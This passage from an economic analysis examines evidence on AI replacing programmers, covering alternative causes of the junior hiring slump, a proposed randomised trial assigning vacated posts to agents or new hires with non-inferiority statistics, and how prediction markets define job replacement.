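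Over-hiring explains less of the 3-point slowdown, because the benchmark already accounts for an industry that stops hiring across all occupations. To explain the slowdown, companies would have to have over-hired coders in particular. That is possible, but the total number of coders in late 2022 was close to its pre-pandemic trend, which suggests that there wasn't a large surplus.

A change in tax law is a more specific possible cause. Until 2022, US companies could deduct the cost of developing software from their taxable income immediately. Starting that year, a law passed in 2017 required them to spread the cost of domestic research, including software development, over five years. Suppose a start-up earned $1 million and spent all of it on developers. Under the old rule, it would have had no taxable profit. Under the new one, it could deduct at most $200,000 in the first year, so it owed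 tax on at least $800,000 that it had already spent. At the federal rate of 21 percent, the tax would be at least $168,000, which is more than the average developer's salary.

Crane and Soto cite one study that found the tax change reduced spending on research and another, with a broader sample, that found no fall in companies' own research. They are somewhat reassured that coders also fell behind in industries where few people write software, since the tax change should matter less there. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025, two months after Indeed's index reached its low. The restored deduction may therefore have contributed to the recovery in postings, but cheaper borrowing would also have helped.

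Offshoring is the hardest of these explanations to rule out. Crane and Soto also applied their method to data entry clerks and found job losses specific to that occupation from the 1990s, possibly because employers moved the work abroad while keeping the rest of their staff in the US. In their data, a bank that replaced its American programmers with programmers in India would look the same as one that replaced its American programmers with AI agents. Neither Crane and Soto nor Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured how much programming has moved abroad.

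The payroll study seems to answer some of these objections for other occupations, but not for programmers. Its results barely change without technology companies or computer occupations, and they also hold in jobs that people can't do from home, so tax law and offshoring can't explain why young receptionists and bookkeepers fell behind. But results that exclude programmers can't rule out these explanations for programmers. The explanations are most plausible for them, because the tax change affected them most and their work is among the easiest to send abroad.

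Remote work may matter even without offshoring, because beginners are harder to train when nobody is in the office. The *AI Economic Indicators* describe a study by Lambert and Schindler in which remote work accounted for the fall in junior hiring in jobs exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed that study's method as closely as they could with payroll data and found that AI exposure still predicted a decline. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was related to remote work.

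### Comparing employers, in the US and abroad

These explanations are easier to separate if researchers know which employers use AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found a sharp fall in junior employment at US firms that adopted AI, compared with firms that didn't, and little change in senior employment. Raymond and Dillon also found that Copilot cut technical hiring by 29 percent. But Meng and Chen cite research in which firms that adopted Copilot hired more entry-level software engineers. Such comparisons may disagree because companies that adopt AI were already planning to expand or economise.

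Evidence from other countries helps test explanations specific to the US. Humlum and Vestergaard found much the same pattern by age in Denmark, where American tax law can't explain why young workers in exposed jobs fell behind. In their January slides, Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe new evidence from the UK as consistent with theirs. Meng and Chen report that French employers hired fewer young people into permanent jobs in highly exposed occupations but also ended fewer of their contracts. This resembles the American payroll data, in which young people who already have jobs mostly keep them.

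The Danish study also provides some of the best evidence against AI as the direct cause. Humlum and Vestergaard knew which employers encouraged their staff to use AI, and found no relationship between that encouragement and changes in employment at the firms. If AI were doing the work of the missing young employees, the decline should be larger where employers encourage its use. This evidence is not conclusive, because staff may use AI without encouragement, and an employer that has barely tried AI may still put off hiring a graduate because of what it expects AI to do in a few years. But in the second case, no model has taken over the graduate's work, and the employer may still hire a graduate later.

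## What test would settle the question?

Employment statistics record how many programmers employers pay, which may differ from how many they need. The statistics are also less precise than they look. Several studies found no clear fall in employment in occupations exposed to AI, but a study with a wide margin of error can miss a fall.

### How much displacement could the data hide?

In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) started from surveys of working Americans. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, respondents spent 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working hours using generative AI and reported that it saved them 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours. Over the main comparison period, that comes to about 0.36 hours saved per hour of use. If employers turned every saved hour into lost jobs, an occupation whose workers spend 10 percent of their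 time using AI would lose about 3.6 percent of its employment.

Meng and Chen then repeated the Budget Lab at Yale's comparison of more and less exposed occupations. By early 2026, employment in the more exposed group had grown by about 1 percent relative to the other, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a 5 percent fall to an 8 percent rise. Their figures imply that workers in the more exposed group spent about 13 percentage points more of their time with AI. The largest loss within the interval is therefore 0.39 percent of employment for each percentage point of time spent with AI. If employers had converted all the reported time savings into job losses, the loss would have been 0.36 percent per point, so the study does not rule out full conversion. Nor does a second comparison, which gave an upper bound of 0.45, against 0.35 for full conversion.

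The data are at least as consistent with no displacement, since the central estimate is a small gain. The gap between 0.39 and 0.36 is also narrow, and Meng and Chen chose several details of the method after seeing the results. One variant of the method excluded full conversion until they raised the number of simulated samples from 499 to almost two million. They also had to assume that time spent with AI rises in proportion to exposure. A rough check across 22 broad groups of occupations suggests it rises more slowly, in which case the data exclude even less.

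The calculation covers all occupations and assumes that employment responds to AI equally in each, so it gives no separate bound for programmers, who use AI far more than most people. If programmers used AI for half their working time and saved time at the same rate, there would be about 16 percent fewer programmers if all the saved time led to job cuts.

Meng and Chen recommend that employment trackers publish the hours people spend with AI in each occupation, which would make estimates of job losses more precise. Somebody would still have to run software without the remaining programmers to find out whether they are necessary.

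### A trial with vacated posts

In the most direct test, researchers would wait for programmers to resign or retire, randomly assign each vacancy to an agent or a new hire, and follow the post for two years. Nobody would lose a job to the experiment, and employers would bear much of the cost anyway because they have to fill the posts.

Field experiments with AI at work have been much less ambitious. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) identified three randomised ones, all on relatively simple tasks. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment that Alibaba ran with 647 customer service workers in August 2024. The company gave 302 of them an AI agent that handled suitable chats under their supervision, while they dealt with the rest. The experiment lasted 17 days, and the next day Alibaba began giving the agent to everybody,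 so no comparison group remained. All the workers stayed in their jobs, so the experiment couldn't show how the agent would do without them.

In a replacement trial, employers would have to enrol each open job before it was randomly assigned to a programmer or an AI agent, and accept either result. Otherwise they might withdraw the hardest jobs whenever an agent was assigned. Researchers should also publish a list of the open jobs that employers kept out of the trial, because similar exclusions probably removed many of the tasks with the most to gain from AI from METR's productivity trial.

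The person hired should be free to use any AI tools, including the same agent, because the employer's real alternative to the agent is a programmer who uses such tools. A new hire also has to learn the system, so the test compares the agent with a weaker programmer than Dana was after five years. Reporting the second year's results separately would show whether the hire outperforms the agent after more time with the system.

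The agent's supervisor must not be a programmer, and the rules have to define in advance who counts as one. They could exclude anyone who has held a programming job or who reads or edits the code during the trial. At the payroll company, this would allow the payroll manager and exclude Luis. Supervision also needs a limit, say ten hours a week, because somebody who writes specifications for an agent all week has taken on a new job.

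The test needs a rule for emergencies. If several hundred firms' wages are wrong the evening before payday, it would be irresponsible to stop Luis from fixing them, but he should record his hours. The post should count as failed once programmers have spent more than, say, 20 hours on it in a year. The vendor's engineers have to count as programmers, because otherwise the vendor could have them quietly repair the code.

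An agent can also appear to succeed because some of Dana's work has moved to Luis. To catch this, researchers would compare total programmer hours at each company before and after the change, and check people's own logs against the record of who edited which file. They would also count unanswered requests and ask colleagues what they had stopped requesting.

The work that reaches colleagues may also be harder. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* describes a telemarketing experiment in which an AI chatbot filtered out uninterested customers, and less skilled sales staff became slower because they were left with the difficult cases. If an agent did Dana's easy tasks and passed the rest to Luis, a count of finished tasks would make the agent look better than it is.

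Pay could also distort the results. Alibaba paid its workers for each suitable chat whether they handled it themselves or supervised the agent, so they had no financial reason to prefer either. Programmers who fear for their jobs may be slow to help an agent, and managers whose bonuses depend on the savings may hide the agent's mistakes. Employers should promise that the outcome won't affect either group's pay.

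Researchers would compare the two groups of posts on five outcomes.

| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Accepted work | Graders who don't know who did the work check a random sample of requests, including unfinished ones |
| Outages | Hours in which people couldn't use the system, weighted by how many it affected |
| Security | Outside testers try to break in at the start, after one year and after two |
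| Cost | Pay, recruitment, AI fees, supervision time and damage from errors |
| Effort to take the system back | Hours that a programmer new to the system needs for a fixed set of changes at the end |

The effort people need to take the system back from the AI is easy to overlook because it matters only if the employer changes its mind. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, by Choi, Huang and colleagues, found lasting harm after a similar handover in debt collection. AI callers were substantially worse than people at getting late borrowers to pay. Handing the borrowers to human callers after six days closed much of the gap, but a year later, those whom AI had called first had still repaid 1 percent less of the original late payment and were more likely to miss later ones. Phone calls by an older AI reveal little about programming, but the experiment shows why researchers should keep measuring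 after people take over again. The software might calculate wages correctly for two years while its code becomes so tangled that Dana's eventual successor needs six weeks to make a one-week change.

### How much worse may the agent be?

A small trial could find no significant difference between agents and people even if the agents were much worse. To avoid this problem, researchers decide before the trial on the largest shortfall they will accept, called the non-inferiority margin. The agents pass only if the whole confidence interval for their shortfall lies below that margin.

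Suppose people complete 90 percent of requests to an acceptable standard, agents complete 89 percent, and the margin is five percentage points. If the interval runs from 4 points worse to 2 points better, the agents pass. If it runs from 8 points worse to 6 points better, the trial is inconclusive. Agents can pass even if the whole interval is on the worse side, for example from 4 points worse to 1 point worse.

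The margin should depend on how much harm the shortfall would do. In the earlier cost example, replacing Dana with the payroll manager and an agent saved about $160,000 a year. That saving would outweigh many late reports but not a leak of every client's bank details, so security needs a much stricter margin than punctuality.

Comparing agents with people takes a lot of posts. Suppose a post fails if programmers have to take it over from the agent, or if its work falls below the agreed standard for three months. (If a person quits and the employer hires another, the post hasn't failed, though any time it stood empty counts against it.) If researchers expect a share p of posts to fail in both groups and set a margin of m, each group needs about

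7.85 × 2p(1 − p) / m²

posts. The 7.85 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of passing agents that are exactly as good as people, and a 2.5 percent chance of passing agents whose true shortfall equals the margin. With p at 10 percent and a margin of ten points, each group needs about 142 posts. Halving the margin to five points raises that to about 566.

Showing that agents seldom fail takes far fewer, because it doesn't require a comparison. If a post has a chance p of failing in any one year, the chance of seeing no failures in n post-years is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent, which is approximately

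p = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Showing that the yearly failure rate is under 5 percent therefore takes about 60 post-years without a failure, such as 30 posts for two years. With one failure it takes about 95 post-years, and with two about 126. A yearly rate of 5 percent isn't especially low either, since about one post in ten would fail within two years.

The formula assumes that failures are independent and equally likely in every year. If 30 posts all used the same model, one bad upgrade could break them all in the same week, so the trial should include several models. If errors build up in the code, the second year will be riskier than the first, so 60 posts followed for one year would be weaker evidence than 30 followed for two.

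### Cheaper tests

An audited register of programming jobs taken over by agents would cost much less than a trial. An employer would enter each job on the day an agent took it over, before anyone knew the outcome, and describe the previous programmer's duties and record. Every few months, auditors would check the payroll, contractors' invoices and code history, and publish both failures and successes. Without audits, the register would contain only what employers chose to admit, as is the case with the AI checkbox on New York's layoff notices.

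If a model did one programmer's job for two years and passed every audit, that would prove a model can replace a programmer. But employers would mostly enter easy jobs in the register of such cases, so the register couldn't settle whether models can replace most programmers.

Researchers could also follow teams that have already cut programmers and compare them with similar teams that didn't. Most of the necessary records already exist, including records of outages, unfinished requests, contractor invoices and later job advertisements, so the results could arrive sooner than those of a new trial. But they would be harder to interpret. A company in financial trouble may cut programmers and neglect its software at the same time, and the effects of that neglect would then look like failures of the agent. Including companies that leave posts empty without using an agent would help show whether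 the agent did the missing programmer's work or the work didn't matter much.

A single company could withdraw human supervision in stages, starting with low-stakes changes such as new reports. At the payroll company, Luis would first review every change the agent makes. Then a computer would pick half of the changes at random for him to review, and the rest would need only the payroll manager's approval. If the changes he didn't review caused no more trouble than the ones he did, his share would fall to a tenth, then to emergencies only, and finally to nothing. Some months later, an outside programmer would check all the changes for unnoticed mistakes.

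Choosing at random which changes Luis reviews shows how much his review helps, which the productivity trials couldn't do. Suppose two serious errors get through in 200 reviewed changes and 12 in 200 unreviewed ones. Luis's review then prevents about ten errors in every 200 changes, and the company still needs a programmer. If the unreviewed changes contained no serious errors, the 3/n rule would put their error rate below 1.5 percent. That still allows up to 15 errors in 1,000 changes, compared with the four a year that Dana let through in the earlier example. Staged withdrawal can therefore show quickly that a company still needs its programmer, but showing that it doesn't would take a long period at the final stage.

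### What result would confirm or refute each claim?

The four versions of the claim, from finishing tasks to replacing most programmers, need different results.

| Claim | Result that would confirm it | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A model finishes many programming tasks | It meets the standard on most of a random sample of the posts' own tasks | It fails all but a few of them |
| A team needs fewer programmers | Companies with an agent use fewer programmer hours in total for the same accepted work | The confidence interval leaves no room for a worthwhile saving |
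| A model has fully replaced at least one programmer for years | One post passes every audit for two years | None, unless auditors could check every attempt |
| Models could replace most programmers | At least 37 of 60 representative posts last two years within the margins, at a lower cost than a programmer with an agent | At most 23 of the 60 do |

If an agent succeeded in at least 37 of 60 posts, we could be 95 percent confident that it could take over more than half of all such posts. If it succeeded in 23 or fewer, we could be equally confident that it could take over fewer than half. A result from 24 to 36 would not settle the question. These thresholds apply only if the posts are a random sample of the profession.

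Even 60 failures in 60 trials couldn't refute the claim that a model can replace at least one programmer. That result would put the success rate below about 5 percent, but 5 percent of the 1.8 million programmer and developer jobs in the US is still 90,000 jobs.

### Would the model be obsolete before the trial ended?

Models improve so quickly that few people would still choose the tested model by the end of a two-year trial. At the recent rate of doubling, the length of tasks the best models can complete would grow about 100-fold in that time. An employer reading the results in 2029 might reasonably ignore a failure by a model from January 2027.

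A success would remain informative for much longer than a failure. If a model filled 30 posts for two years, later models could presumably do the same, though the employer would still have to check that they cost no more. But a failure would remain relevant to the original claim. A claim that a model available in 2026 can do a programmer's job for years is about that model, so better models released later can't make it true.

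To keep the results useful, researchers could enrol new posts every three months, each time with the best model available. Some posts would keep their original model, which would have to be open-weight or one the vendor had promised to keep running. The others would receive every upgrade, and researchers would record the date of each to see whether it caused new errors.

Researchers would publish results after six months, one year and two years. Once the first posts had ended, they could check how well the six-month results had predicted the final ones. If nearly all the posts that eventually failed had shown a growing number of repeated mistakes by six months, that might be long enough to judge a newer model. If the failures came without warning, researchers would have to wait for the final results for newer models too.

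### Do bets and forecasts ask about jobs or tasks?

People who bet on replacement have to define it, and most have chosen to bet on something else. The number of developers is the easiest thing to check. On 5 December 2026, Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, which combines many people's forecasts, gave a median forecast of 1.4 percent fewer US software developers in 2027 than in 2025, 6.7 percent fewer in 2030 and 10.4 percent fewer in 2035. For 2035, it gave a 25 percent chance of a fall of more than 32 percent and a 25 percent chance of a rise of more than 5 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, by contrast, expects 10 percent growth over the same decade in a group that also includes analysts and testers.

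Metaculus will settle these questions with official counts of people in each occupation. The count could rise even if agents replaced half of today's developers, as long as new companies hired enough other developers. Metaculus forecasters also expect developers' median hourly wage to be almost 10 percent higher in 2035 than in 2025, so they don't seem to expect employers to lose interest in them.

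Wink (2026), in *Who are entrepreneurs enemies?*, describes a debate with the investor Brian Brackeen, who thought AI would soon replace software developers. They bet a cheesesteak on whether developer jobs would fall by May 2026. Manifold's prediction market on the bet, *Will there be more software developers employed in the United States*, compares official figures for June 2026 and June 2025. It describes Brackeen's side as expecting a fall because of AI and macroeconomic conditions. Brackeen could therefore win if high interest rates reduced developer jobs, even if AI replaced no developers.

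The Manifold market *When will American software engineers start to face significant disemployment?* uses an even cruder measure, a fall of about 50 percent in either developers' pay or their number. A severe slump could cause such a fall without AI, and a model could replace a third of all programmers without reaching that threshold.

Other questions describe the work, and some have led to arguments about whether they mean tasks or jobs. Manifold's *Will there be entry-level AI coders by 2026?* lists tasks such a coder should do, including editing code, writing tests, submitting changes and discussing requirements with managers. In January 2026 its creator decided the answer was no, having found that it was not yet useful to give Claude Code a junior developer's workload and only review the results. A trader objected that the written criteria did not include this test. The creator replied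 that the question was whether one would be indifferent between an AI and a new entry-level coder, which is closer to a judgement about a job than a check of the listed tasks.

Manifold's market *Will the first AI model that saturates Humanity's Last Exam be employable* has looser criteria than its title suggests. The title is about whether a model that masters the exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, could be employed as a software engineer. But the market can also resolve to yes if the model only saves labour, by letting the market creator's company, ZeroPath, do the same work with 20 percent fewer people. One trader pointed out that by this standard a car also replaces an engineer, because it saves a team of eight more than eight hours a day in travel. In May 2026 the market gave an 81 percent chance of yes, which many people could misread as the chance that a model can do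 an engineer's job.

Another Manifold question is about how long after AI passes the hardest engineering benchmarks people will stop being hired as software engineers. It resolves even if the job title survives with a different meaning, so the market could count the occupation as gone even if every programmer kept a job. Manifold's *As predicted by AI 2027, will AI surpass all living humans* is about coding ability, but a commenter read it as requiring an agent that could do all of any developer's technical work, including setting priorities and monitoring live systems. The 17.8 percent forecast for Metaculus' *What percentage of developers in 2026 will believe that AI will eventually* fully replace them measures developers' opinions, not tasks or jobs.

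AI companies have published their own criteria. For a risk report in February 2026, Anthropic asked staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). The question was about doing a job, but the answers were opinions. METR thought they provided little evidence because the sample was small and the questions were badly framed and too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the model couldn't automate research. In September Anthropic judged that its newer model Fable 5.1 was still "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers".

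The AI Futures Project forecasts an "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This criterion is closer to job replacement than most because the AI would have to manage without the engineers. But the company would still have researchers who can program, and nobody can observe its choice because it never has to make one. A reader of the forecasts suggested using a threshold for AI spending as a fraction of payroll instead. That would be easier to observe, but some teams already spend more on AI than on salaries while keeping their programmers.

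A better question would be whether, by the end of 2029, independent auditors will have confirmed that a coding agent has done a previously full-time programming job for two years. The agent's work would have to be as good as the previous programmer's, within a margin set in advance, and cost less than a programmer using the same agent. Other programmers could spend no more than 20 hours a year on the job. A companion question could be what share of a random sample of vacated programming jobs will meet the same conditions.
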